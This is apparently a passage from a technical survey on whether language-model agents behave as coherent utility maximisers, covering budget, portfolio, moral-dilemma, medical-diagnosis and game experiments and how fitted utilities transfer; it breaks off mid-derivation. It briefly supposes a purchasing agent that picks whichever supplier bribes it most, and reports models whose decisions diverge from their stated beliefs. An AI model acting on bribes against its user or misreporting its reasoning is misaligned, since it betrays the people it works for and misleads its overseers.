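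These penalties usually change gradually as the answers change, which makes them more useful for training than a simple pass or fail. Andrews also suggests using a second model to find problems that expose contradictions, and penalising the system if it answers differently when the same problem is reworded. A developer who trains on these penalties will need other evidence that the agent fits the declared utility function, because the agent that always spends half its budget on each good has a penalty of zero even if its user wanted only pens.

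A coherent agent can still have a terrible objective. For example, a purchasing agent that always chose the supplier offering it the largest bribe could pass every test in this family. Andrews therefore wants the penalties to supplement other training signals and evaluations.

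## What have the tests found in language models?

Language models have passed some consistency tests almost perfectly and clearly failed others. In 2023, GPT-3.5, an early chat model from OpenAI, divided budgets between two goods more consistently than human subjects. In 2026, researchers asked seven newer models which of two people a runaway car should hit, and no single ranking of the people could explain the answers. These results are compatible because the studies covered different contexts and defined failure differently.

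### Budgets and portfolios

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in four areas: risk, time, social preferences and food. According to Andrews, the model's average CCEI was above 0.997 in every area. A score of 0.997 means that the choices are consistent if the experimenter ignores rejected bundles that would have saved less than 0.3 percent of the budget.

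Andrews cautions that the tasks involved only two goods and relatively few budgets. Even in the risk tasks, a high CCEI doesn't show that the model maximised expected utility. Specialised personas lowered GARP compliance in Wen's study, so passing under one persona is weak evidence that a model would pass under another.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested twelve newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Each question gave the expected return and standard deviation (a measure of how much the return varies) of two portfolios. The model had to answer with a single letter, without writing its reasoning first. For the seven models with public weights, they read the probability of each letter directly from the network. For most of the others, they repeated the questions and counted the answers.

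All twelve models favoured a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk whenever one was available. Buchanan and Foster report transitivity scores from 0.957 to 1.000, although Claude 4.5 Haiku's score in their results table is 0.857. Random choices would score about 0.5, because the test counts only triples in which the first two choices imply an answer to the third.

An agent that looked only at expected returns would also pass both tests. To find out how the models treated risk, Buchanan and Foster fitted the utility function

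$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

where *μ* is the expected return in percent, *σ* is the standard deviation, and a higher *β* means more aversion to risk. Every model had a positive *β*, from about 0.003 for two Qwen 3 models to 0.011 for Ministral 3. Suppose one portfolio returns 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10, and another returns 10 percent with a standard deviation of 30. With *β* = 0.003, their utilities are about 4.6 and 7, so the riskier portfolio is better. With *β* = 0.011, they are about 3.6 and −1, so the safer one is.

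These functions describe the models' leanings better than they describe individual answers. In the fitted model, the log odds of choosing one portfolio over another equal *κ* times the difference in utility. Ministral's *κ* is only 0.098, so Ministral would choose the safer portfolio in about 61 percent of samples, even though its utility function clearly ranks that portfolio higher. If a developer promised that at most 5 percent of sampled choices would depart from the function, the promise would fail for this pair, where about 39 percent would.

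Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow two risk attitudes they had chosen in advance, and its choices closely matched those attitudes. For simple portfolio questions, a developer may therefore be able to train a model to fit a chosen utility function, instead of only measuring the one it already fits.

### Adding an option that nobody should want

The models did worst on independence of irrelevant alternatives, which concerns adding a third option to the menu while leaving the first two as they are. In the version Buchanan and Foster tested, the odds of choosing *A* over *B* must stay the same when the experimenter adds *C*, a portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either. This condition differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which concerns mixing a third lottery into two existing ones.

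If *D* is the change in the logarithm of those odds, the score is

$$I = \frac{2}{1+e^{|D|}}$$

The average scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. A score of 0.122 corresponds to a roughly 15-fold change in the odds, and 0.920 to a change of about 17 percent.

A low score counts against a logit model with fixed utilities and a fixed level of noise, but the agent may still prefer the same option. If the odds of choosing *A* over *B* fall from 1,000 to 1 to about 67 to 1, the agent still chooses *A* almost every time. If they start at 2 to 1, the same proportional drop makes *B* the more likely choice by more than 7 to 1. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strengths of their preferences are not, which matters mainly when two options are close in value.

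The models also showed position bias when options A and B were identical portfolios. An unbiased model would have chosen each half the time. Llama 3.1 8B came closest, with a split of about 58 to 42, while Gemma 4 31B and Claude 4.6 Sonnet chose the same position almost every time. This bias does no harm when the options are identical, but it affects how to interpret the other results.

### Can one ranking explain a model's choices?

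With dozens of items, each item takes part in many comparisons, and a single set of scores has to account for all of them. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted such scores with a Thurstonian model, which takes its name from the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It is a random utility model like the logit model, but with normally distributed noise. If the noise has the same standard deviation *σ* for every item,

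$$\Pr(i \text{ over } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta_i-\theta_j}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where *θ* is an item's score and *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose an agent chooses *A* over *B* 84 percent of the time, and *B* over *C* equally often. The model then predicts that it will choose *A* over *C* about 98 percent of the time. If no scores fit the actual frequencies, the fitting program settles on a compromise.

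To test expected utility, an experimenter has to offer a model lotteries as well as guaranteed outcomes, and check whether the score fitted to each lottery is close to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' scores. According to Andrews, Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models mostly satisfy the expected-utility axioms but sometimes have unappealing goals.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, criticise the assumption behind this kind of fitting. It treats every inconsistency as noise around one ordering, and the program will return an ordering whether or not the agent has one. They tested the assumption on seven open-weight models and four tasks:

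- which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, using cases from the Moral Machine experiment
- which of two jokes is funnier
- which of two US cities has more people
- which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life

Each task had 50 items, and every model compared all 1,225 pairs. To reduce the effect of wording and position, Chawla and colleagues used four versions of each prompt, showed the items in both orders and labelled them with random letters.

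Their test builds on strong stochastic transitivity. They first order the items by how often each one wins on average. For three items *A*, *B* and *C* in that order, the shortfall is

$$\max\{\max(p_{AB},p_{BC})-p_{AC},\,0\}$$

where *p*_AB is the share of trials in which the agent chooses *A* over *B*. If *p*_AB is 0.7, *p*_BC is 0.8 and *p*_AC is 0.6, the shortfall is 0.2. Some shortfalls will appear by chance even if the agent has only one ordering, because each frequency comes from a limited number of answers. Chawla and colleagues therefore fit a curve on which the chance of choosing one item over another can only rise with the gap between their average winning rates. They simulate 1,000 sets of answers from this curve and compare the average shortfall in the simulations with the real one.

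In nearly all combinations of model and task, the observed shortfalls were too large to be explained by a single ordering with the same kind of independent noise on every item. This also held within each combination of prompt version and presentation order, so mixing different prompts can't explain it. But the size of the excess varied widely. It was 0.0924 for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas and only 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, an excess few users would notice.

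In one example, GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. These preferences form a cycle, so they also rule out Thurstonian models in which the amount of normal noise differs between items. Such models can violate strong stochastic transitivity, but the item with the higher score is always chosen more than half the time. Setting the interface to return the most likely answer wouldn't help, because GPT-OSS 20B would then follow the cycle every time.

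### Several orderings in one model

Choices can form a cycle even if each of them comes from a consistent ordering, just as a board's majority votes can be cyclic when every member has transitive preferences. Chawla and colleagues therefore fitted a mixture. Before each answer, the agent draws ordering *k* with probability *π*ₖ. It then tosses a fair coin with probability *α*ₖ and otherwise makes a logit choice using that ordering's scores:

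$$\Pr(i \text{ over } j)=\sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+\frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right]$$

They allowed up to five orderings and calculated an effective number, which gives little weight to orderings that the agent rarely uses. Two orderings used equally often count as 2, while a split of 90 to 10 counts as about 1.4. The results were:

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
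|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

(An asterisk marks an estimate for which the fitting procedure did not converge well.)

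In eight of the 28 combinations, the fit produced a single ordering. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B consistently protected children and pregnant women at the expense of executives and criminals. It took about three orderings to describe the same model's choices about jokes, so a developer can't infer from its moral choices that it will be as consistent about humour. Results also don't carry over from an older model in the same family, since the overall moral rankings of Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B had a correlation of only 0.06.

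A model's answers can fit a single ordering that is inaccurate. Chawla and colleagues suggest that some models gave consistent answers about half-lives because they had learned so little about half-lives that they fell back on one uninformative ranking. Models that have learned some of the facts may instead make several conflicting errors. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its orderings and 41st in its most common one.

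The shortfall test rejected a single ordering even for Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas, where one ordering was enough for the mixture. The results can differ because the test checks for any excess inconsistency, while the mixture gains an ordering only if it helps explain the answers. Extra orderings may not be able to explain some of the inconsistency. The test also uses average winning rates to approximate the underlying scores, which works best when the scores are close together.

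To check that the mixture wasn't just fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues held back a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture matched or beat a single ordering in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas and little or no gain on jokes and city populations. This supports using the mixture to predict choices, but Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise shared between items could produce similar patterns and that nobody has independently confirmed the orderings.

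If the mixture is right, a developer can predict how often an agent will choose each item without knowing which ordering will determine the next answer. But where two equally common orderings disagree strongly, any prediction of a single sampled choice will be wrong about half the time.

### Reasoning before answering

Tak and colleagues found that models from several families violated the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms less often when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. They concluded that economists shouldn't treat models that answer without reasoning as having coherent preferences.

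They tested completeness by swapping the order of two options and checking that the model made the same choice. For transitivity, they had the model choose between each pair in a set of three options. For continuity, they offered it either 20 dollars for certain or a lottery paying 30 or 10 dollars, raised the chance of winning 30 in steps of five percentage points, and checked that the model switched only once. For independence, they mixed the same third lottery into both options and checked whether the choice reversed.

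The continuity and independence prompts instructed the model to maximise its monetary gain. A model could pass by calculating expected values correctly, so its answers would be weak evidence of what it would choose without that instruction. The completeness and transitivity prompts didn't always set a goal, so the answers to them are better evidence of a model's own preferences.

Earlier work had also tested calculation more than preference. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models, up to GPT-4 Turbo, with multiple-choice questions on 49 elements of rational decision making, each with one correct answer. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters couldn't reliably beat random guessing. A high score would have shown that a model could apply decision theory to the numbers in a question, but not that a utility function predicts its choices when a question has no correct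 answer.

Tak and colleagues found similar behaviour in risk questions without an explicit goal. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B switched sharply from the certain amount to the gamble once the gamble's expected value was higher. Without reasoning, the tested models' choices often barely changed with the expected value. Expected money is therefore a promising utility function for the reasoning model on simple gambles with stated probabilities.

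The expected-utility model would fail if the prompt assigned an emotion. When Tak and colleagues told the reasoning model to act as if it were mildly afraid, it never gambled, even when the gamble was worth more. The models also valued items inconsistently when buying and selling. On average, they stated a lower minimum price for selling items such as mugs and notebooks than their maximum price for buying them, so a trader could sell a mug to such a model and buy it back for less.

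A model that reasons won't necessarily choose consistently in every domain. Among the seven models that Chawla and colleagues tested on the moral dilemmas, one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, had the smallest excess of shortfalls, and another, OLMo 3 7B, had the largest. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

### Do stated beliefs match decisions?

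When a task doesn't supply probabilities, the developer might ask the agent for them. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked whether such answers fit the agent's decisions. In one conversation, a model estimated the probability that a patient had a certain condition. In another, it saw the same information and diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide. The four tasks concerned heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children, with 200 cases each. The models were GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout.

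A model's stated probability should reflect all the information it used to judge whether a patient was ill. Suppose a model gives every patient in two groups a 30 percent chance of heart disease but diagnoses it only in the first group. If the disease is more common in that group, the model's decisions used information that its stated probability left out. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test.

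The failure rules out not only strict expected-utility maximisers but also a broad class of noisy choosers, including the logit model. None of them could make these decisions if the stated probabilities were its real beliefs, whatever its utility function. To keep the claim testable, Yamin and colleagues assume only that utility depends on the decision and the patient's true condition, not on the description of the patient.

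The missing information was often small. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by an average of about 5 percent for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, 6 percent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 15 percent for Llama-4 Scout. Only the averages for GPT-5 with high reasoning and Llama-4 Scout were clearly above zero. A model could fail the test just by rounding its stated probabilities, because its decisions might depend on the unrounded figures.

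The second test checks whether higher stated probabilities consistently shift decisions towards those that suit a patient with the condition. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. Six gave no clear evidence of a consistent shift, and Llama-4 Scout violated the requirement on fever.

A model can pass these tests even if its stated probabilities are inconsistent with one another. For example, the probability that a patient has diabetes should equal the average of the probabilities with and without regular exercise, weighted by how likely the patient is to exercise. Yamin and colleagues ran similar checks and found substantial errors, including in models whose decisions had closely followed their stated probabilities.

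Tak and colleagues' tests with unknown probabilities are harder to interpret. Most models almost always preferred to bet on drawing red from an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls rather than from one with unknown numbers. This is consistent with expected utility, because a model might assign red a lower probability in the second urn. The model would violate expected utility if it also preferred the first urn when betting on black, as in Ellsberg's problem.

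### Why the findings seem to conflict

The largest apparent conflict is between Tak and colleagues, who found frequent violations in models without reasoning, and Buchanan and Foster, who found almost perfect transitivity in twelve such models. Much of it may come from how they handled the order of the options. Suppose an agent's preference for *A* over *B* adds 1 to the log odds of choosing *A*, and listing an option first adds 3 to its log odds. The agent will choose *A* about 98 percent of the time when *A* comes first but only 12 percent of the time when it comes second. Buchanan and Foster averaged the log odds over both orders, which cancels the position bias and leaves a consistent preference for *A*, even though a user who asks once with *A* second will usually get *B*. Tak and colleagues would have counted the reversal as a violation of completeness.

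The portfolios were also easier to compare than many of the other options. Each had two numbers, which a model could combine with a simple rule. Many of Tak and colleagues' questions were about moral choices, such as whether to lie to save a life, which have no obvious common scale. Still, numerical questions don't guarantee consistency. Four of the seven models in Chawla and colleagues' study needed several orderings for city populations.

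A test with more items will also find more contradictions, even if the agent is equally consistent in each comparison, because three items form only one triple that can be inconsistent, while 50 form 19,600. The measures also differ in whether they account for the size of a contradiction. A CCEI falls only slightly if two conflicting purchases differ by a few cents, but the shortfall test counts how often each option is chosen, regardless of the stakes.

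### Which contexts have been tested?

| Context | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two-good budgets | GPT-3.5 | Very high GARP consistency on average; expected utility not established (*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*) |
| Portfolios with two numbers each, answers without reasoning | Twelve models | Passed the dominance test; mostly transitive after averaging over both orders; odds changed when a worse option was added (Buchanan and Foster) |
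| Short economic and moral questions | Several model families | Better axiom compliance with reasoning; frequent violations without it (Tak and colleagues) |
| 50 moral cases, jokes, cities or isotopes | Seven open-weight models | Single ordering rejected in nearly all cases, though one was enough for prediction in some (Chawla and colleagues) |
| Medical diagnoses | GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout | Stated probabilities incomplete; decisions often followed them (Yamin and colleagues) |

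None of these studies fixed a utility function and a margin in advance and then counted violations on fresh choices from a declared domain, as the office-equipment declaration requires. Chawla and colleagues came closest by predicting pairs that they had held back, but they measured the error in choice frequencies and didn't set a maximum error for passing. The portfolio results suggest that such a test might succeed on portfolio choices, especially if the interface always returns the most likely answer and the options aren't too close in value.

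The studies also used short written questions and did not test agents that browse shops, read sellers' descriptions, remember earlier orders or spend real money over many steps. None of them applied the Echenique–Saito axiom, so it remains open whether a language model's purchases under uncertainty fit a single set of beliefs and a single utility function for money.

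## Does a fitted utility function carry over to new tasks and interfaces?

Developers will often want to reuse a fitted utility function in a new product, a different kind of task or a redesigned interface, but it does not always carry over. Expected-utility models that economists fit to one group of people predict the choices of another group fairly well. However, language models' preferences between outcomes have predicted very little about how well they work towards those outcomes. A small web agent changed its most likely choice in about half of all situations when researchers only reordered the information it saw.

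### How to measure transfer

Suppose a developer fits a utility function to the prices an agent will pay for printers, then uses it to predict what the agent will pay for chairs. The transfer error is the average size of the mistakes on chairs. Five economists built on this idea to forecast how well a model will predict in a domain that nobody has sampled yet. They use "domain" to mean a source of data, such as one group of experimental subjects, which is narrower than its meaning in "declared domain".

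A transfer error is hard to interpret on its own, because some agents are hard to predict with any model. Let *ρ*(*A*) be the prediction rule that a method produces from the data in domain *A*, and let *e*(*ρ*(*A*), *B*) be that rule's error in domain *B*. The normalised transfer error is

$$\frac{e(\rho(A),B)}{\min_{\rho'} e(\rho'(B),B)}$$

The denominator is the lowest error that any of the compared methods achieves when fitted directly to *B*. A third measure, transfer deterioration, is a method's transfer error divided by that same method's error after refitting to *B*.

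For example, the function fitted to printers might miss chair prices by 6 dollars, while refitting it to chairs reduces the error to 5 dollars and the best available method reduces it to 4. The transfer error is then 6 dollars, the normalised error is 6/4 = 1.5, and the deterioration is 6/5 = 1.2. Deterioration helps a developer decide whether to refit, but a value close to 1 doesn't show that the predictions are accurate, because a method that predicts badly everywhere can also have one.

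To forecast the error in a new domain, the economists proceed as follows:

1. Collect data from *n* domains.
2. Fit the method to one domain and measure its error in another. Repeat this for every ordered pair, which gives 1,892 errors for 44 domains.
3. Sort the errors and take the 5th and 95th percentiles as the limits of the forecast interval.
4. Reduce the claimed confidence, because none of these pairs includes the new domain.

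If *q* is the upper percentile (here 0.95) and the method learns from *r* domains at a time, the new error falls inside the interval with a probability of at least

$$2q\,\frac{n-r}{n+1}-1$$

With 44 domains and *r* = 1, this is just over 81 percent. The fraction comes from counting pairs. If the new domain is interchangeable with the other 44, the pair that matters is equally likely to be any of the 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs. The analyst has seen 1,892 of them, or 43/45.

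### Models of people choosing lotteries

The economists applied this method to 44 groups of subjects from 14 experimental papers. The subjects had given certainty equivalents for lotteries with two prizes. A certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount that someone considers exactly as good as the lottery.

The methods included expected utility with a single parameter for risk aversion and cumulative prospect theory, which also allows for people distorting probabilities and treating losses differently from gains. The economists compared these theories with machine-learning methods, including a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

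When they fitted and tested each method within the same group, the random forest did better than both theories in 38 of the 44 groups. On average, the error was 21 percent higher for expected utility than for the random forest, and 6 percent higher for prospect theory. But the order changed when they moved each method to a different group. The 81 percent forecast intervals were:

| Method | Normalised transfer error | Transfer deterioration |
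|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.04 to 2.14 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 1.02 to 2.62 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
| Random forest | 1.02 to 6.42 | 1.02 to 6.42 |

Expected utility, prospect theory and the random forest can all transfer almost perfectly, but the random forest's bad cases are much worse. The random forest beat prospect theory in about 35 percent of the pairs, usually by a small margin, but in the worst pair its error was almost 33 times as large as prospect theory's. Expected utility was the least accurate within a group but had the lowest upper limit for new groups.

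The theories had an advantage when the lotteries changed between groups, but it disappeared when every group faced nearly the same ones. Thirty of the groups came from one study of 30 countries. Twenty-nine countries used the same 27 lotteries, and the other used 23 of them. Among these groups, the intervals for transfer error were indistinguishable across methods. People in different countries valued the lotteries differently, but this harmed all the methods in the same way.

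Suppose subjects value an even chance of 10 dollars or nothing at 3 dollars. The utility function *u*(*x*) = *x*^0.58 fits this answer. It predicts a value of about 10.90 dollars for a new lottery with a 10 percent chance of 20 dollars and a 90 percent chance of 10 dollars. A decision tree that has learned only from the first answer predicts 3 dollars for every lottery, including the new one, which pays at least 10 dollars.

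In three of the groups, all the lotteries had the same two prizes, with only the probabilities varying. According to a simple rule the economists fitted to their results, the random forest's error is about 5.5 times that of prospect theory after learning from one of these groups, and about 1.4 times otherwise. The random forest also transferred more reliably when it learned from three groups instead of one.

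A developer can likewise choose between fitting a utility function and training a machine-learning model to predict an agent's choices without one. The results for people suggest that such a model might do slightly better on familiar kinds of orders and much worse on unfamiliar ones. This extrapolation may not hold, because human subjects in all 44 groups understood a lottery in broadly the same way, while a learned agent may behave quite differently when only the format of the question changes.

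### What the forecast assumes

The guarantee holds only if the new domain comes from the same process as the old ones. It fails if a developer tests an agent on five product categories that are easy to simulate and then deploys it on a sixth because customers asked for it.

The economists show how to allow for a limited difference. Suppose that no sample is more than *Γ* times as likely, or less than 1/*Γ* times as likely, under the new process as under the old one. The analyst then recalculates the upper limit using the least favourable weights that this allows, and the guarantee for that limit falls from *q*(*n* − *r*)/(*n* + 1) to

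$$q\,\frac{n-r}{n+\Gamma^2}$$

With 44 domains, the guarantee falls from 91 percent to 85 percent for *Γ* = 2 and to 59 percent for *Γ* = 5. The analyst has to use judgement to choose *Γ*, because there is no data from the new process.

The analyst also has to decide what counts as a domain. If the economists treat each of the 14 papers as a domain, instead of each group of subjects, the guarantee for their interval drops from 81 percent to 65, although the data are the same. The interval then supports a forecast about a new paper, rather than about another group of subjects, possibly from a paper already in the collection.

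A developer who has tested an agent in only a few interfaces can get only a weak guarantee. With five interfaces, even using the largest observed error as the upper limit gives a guarantee of only 4/6, or 67 percent. A 95 percent guarantee needs at least 39 interfaces. Running more probes in each interface makes the measured errors more precise but doesn't reduce the number of interfaces needed.

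An interface update is particularly awkward because the versions before and after it aren't interchangeable, but the developer may still be able to treat whole updates as interchangeable. If the developer has recorded how well its fitted function still fit after each of forty past updates, it can use those records to forecast the effect of the next one, provided the next update is of the same general kind. The method works with any measure of error, including the rate at which the agent's choices violate the developer's declaration.

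### Preferring an outcome and working for it

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether utilities fitted to a language model's choices between outcomes also predict how well the model performs. They used seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and four kinds of outcome: numbers of lives saved among people of a given religion, people of a given nationality, or animals of a given species, and a set of policy proposals. They fitted a Thurstonian ranking for each model and kind of outcome. The rankings predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4 percent and a minimum of 88.9 percent.

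The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translated texts from Chinese into English. Each prompt described the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Every model did each task twice, once with a promised outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once with one from the bottom third. Three language models judged which text was better without seeing the promised outcomes.

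Over 8,400 pairs, the texts written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Zhou and Ackerman ran the same kind of comparison with other changes to the prompt:

| First prompt | Second prompt | Wins for the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
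| Explicit call for effort | No such call | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

These comparisons rule out some simple explanations for the null result. The models were able to write better, since a direct call for effort improved the texts in 25 of the 28 combinations, and the judges could detect the improvement. The models didn't simply ignore the promised consequences either, because they wrote worse texts when the consequence was harmful. (Zhou and Ackerman excluded outright refusals from that comparison.)

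The null result doesn't refute expected-utility maximisation in general. Suppose that extra effort raises a model's chance of winning by *h* but lowers its utility by *k*, and that the model values the promised outcome *w* units more than losing. A maximiser makes the effort if *h* × *w* is greater than *k*. If *k* is zero, it will try equally hard for any outcome it prefers to losing, so replacing a good outcome with a better one makes no difference. That explanation doesn't fit well here, because a model already trying as hard as it could should have had little effort to add when the prompt called for more.

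The other possibility is that *h* is zero. A model may treat the sponsor as fictional, or it may not expect better writing to affect the result. Its preferences could then be real without influencing the text. The harmful outcomes reduced quality, but a model may have learned to write worse in response to harmful-sounding text without believing anything about what the sponsor will do. The experiment can't distinguish a model that doesn't believe the promise from one that believes it but doesn't care.

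The interval is also consistent with a small effect, up to a win rate of about 53.6 percent. The study concerns the quality of single texts, so it provides no direct evidence about which actions an agent would take over many steps to reach an outcome it prefers.

The finding means that a fitted utility function may predict held-out choices very accurately but fail to predict the agent's behavior on other tasks. For example, a purchasing agent might reliably choose supplier X over supplier Y, yet negotiate no harder on X's behalf than on Y's. A developer who wants to predict how the agent negotiates would need to test it in negotiations.

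Preferences seem to carry over to some tasks. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, while effects on task performance were mixed or absent. This may be because recommending a charity is much more like choosing between outcomes than writing a good translation is, although neither study varied the similarity of the tasks systematically.

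### Stated costs and revealed costs

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a developer could skip the fitting and ask the model for its utility function. They used the four medical tasks from their earlier comparison of stated beliefs and decisions, and described a model's preferences by three costs: *c*_FP for diagnosing a healthy patient, *c*_FN for missing the condition and *c*_D for deferring the decision.

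If a model assigns a patient a probability *p* of having the condition, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *c*_FP for diagnosing it, *p* × *c*_FN for ruling it out and *c*_D for deferring. Suppose *c*_FP is 1, *c*_FN is 4 and *c*_D is 0.5. At a probability of 10 percent, ruling the condition out has the lowest expected cost, 0.4. At 30 percent, deferring has the lowest, and at 60 percent, diagnosing does. At a given probability, the decision depends only on the ratios between the costs.

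Yamin and colleagues again collected probabilities and decisions separately, then used a logit model to fit cost ratios to the decisions. They also asked the language models to report their own costs. The table gives the percentage of decisions that each set of costs explains. For the last column, they added the language model's stated probability to the prompt and refitted the costs to the new decisions.

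| Model | Costs the model reported for the task | Costs fitted to its decisions | Costs refitted with a probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 | 74.6 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 | 82.2 | 86.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2 | 73.1 | 94.5 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8 | 61.3 | 85.0 |

The costs the models reported did badly. All the models overstated how much more weight they gave to a missed condition than to a false alarm. Asking for the costs again with a specific patient's details didn't reliably help, and it lowered DeepSeek-R1's score to 32.4 percent. The fitted costs had an advantage because they were scored on the same decisions they were fitted to, but with only two free ratios, this is unlikely to explain gaps as large as those for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

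The last column shows that the decisions became much more consistent, but the fitted costs also changed. In some of the tasks, the models had almost always deferred, which implies that their cost of deferring was close to zero. With a probability in the prompt, they deferred less often, as if that cost had become high. Costs fitted to the original prompt would therefore have been wrong for the new one, although the patients and the possible decisions were the same.

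Yamin and colleagues measured this failure by predicting how much each model would gain from seeing the correct probabilities if its costs stayed the same. The predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual gains, so models predicted to gain more tended to gain less. When the researchers used costs refitted to the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75. This supports their explanation that the costs had changed, but a developer couldn't use the refitted costs to forecast the new decisions, because the refitting requires those decisions as data.

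Telling a model which costs to use worked better. The fitted ratios usually moved towards the requested ones, though they moved the wrong way in 12.5 percent of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and in 25 percent with minimal reasoning. Predictions that assumed full compliance correlated at 0.56 with the actual gains. A developer can state the desired utility function in the prompt, as long as they test whether the agent follows it.

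### From one game to another

Fitting utilities gets harder when the result of a choice depends on other agents. A model may cooperate because it cares about its partner, because it expects the partner to return the favour or because it has misjudged the partner. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, used three games in which an agent's own interest can conflict with that of the group:

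- In a public goods game, players contribute to a shared fund that benefits everyone.
- In a collective-risk dilemma, the group risks a loss if its members don't contribute enough between them.
- In a common-pool resource dilemma, players draw on a shared resource that they can exhaust.

The same utility function covers all three games. It puts weights on the agent's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and environmental outcomes.

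Abels and colleagues estimate these weights together with several ways in which an agent may fall short of maximising. An agent may discount later consequences, look only one step ahead, repeat its last action out of habit or occasionally choose without regard to value. With a discount factor *δ*, the value of taking action *a* in situation *s* is

$$Q(s,a) = E\left[\Delta U + \delta\, V(s') \mid s,a\right]$$

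where Δ*U* is the immediate change in utility and *V*(*s*′) is the value of the best way to continue from the next situation. If *δ* is 1, the agent cares only about the final result. If it is 0, the agent considers only the next step.

A fitted utility function may not carry over to a new task if the model is wrong about how well the agent plans. Suppose an agent wants to preserve a stock of fish but looks only one round ahead. It takes a large catch because most of the damage will appear later. A modeller who assumes perfect planning will conclude that the agent doesn't care about the fish, and will then mispredict its choices in a one-round game, where planning isn't needed.

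Abels and colleagues gave language models 24 personas with different priorities. Each persona played the games and completed 15 standard tests of social and environmental preferences. Preferences fitted to these tests didn't consistently predict choices in the games, but those fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others.

This result favours fitting a function to behaviour in a task close to the intended one, rather than to questionnaire answers. The three games had the same kinds of outcome and all involved a partner, so the result is weaker evidence about transfer to a task with a different structure. The fitted weights also varied between games, although they broadly reflected the priorities in the personas. A fitted function can therefore help predict choices in a new game without being a fixed property of the agent.

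### The same decisions in a different format

Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, examined what a language model learns from the interface it trains in. Their training objective rewards success but penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, which here is the model before this training. Under this objective, the best policy gives every action *a* in situation *s* a score:

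$$F^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) + \tau \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$$

Here *Q*\* is the long-term value of the action, *π*_ref is the probability that the reference model would take it, and *τ* sets the strength of the penalty. The policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of *F*\*/*τ*. This is the logit model with the score *F*\* in place of expected utility.

An action can therefore have a high score because it leads to good results or because the reference model was already likely to take it. Only the differences between total scores can be inferred from the agent's choices, so a utility function fitted to those choices will count the reference model's tendencies as preferences. If a new interface changes those tendencies but not the results of the actions, the fitted function will make wrong predictions.

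Mu and colleagues split the error of an agent in a new interface into three parts. Let *F*₁\* and *F*₂\* be the best scores in the training interface and the new one, and let *F̂*₁ and *F̂*₂ be the scores that the agent's actual choices imply. All scores are relative to the average in the same situation. Then

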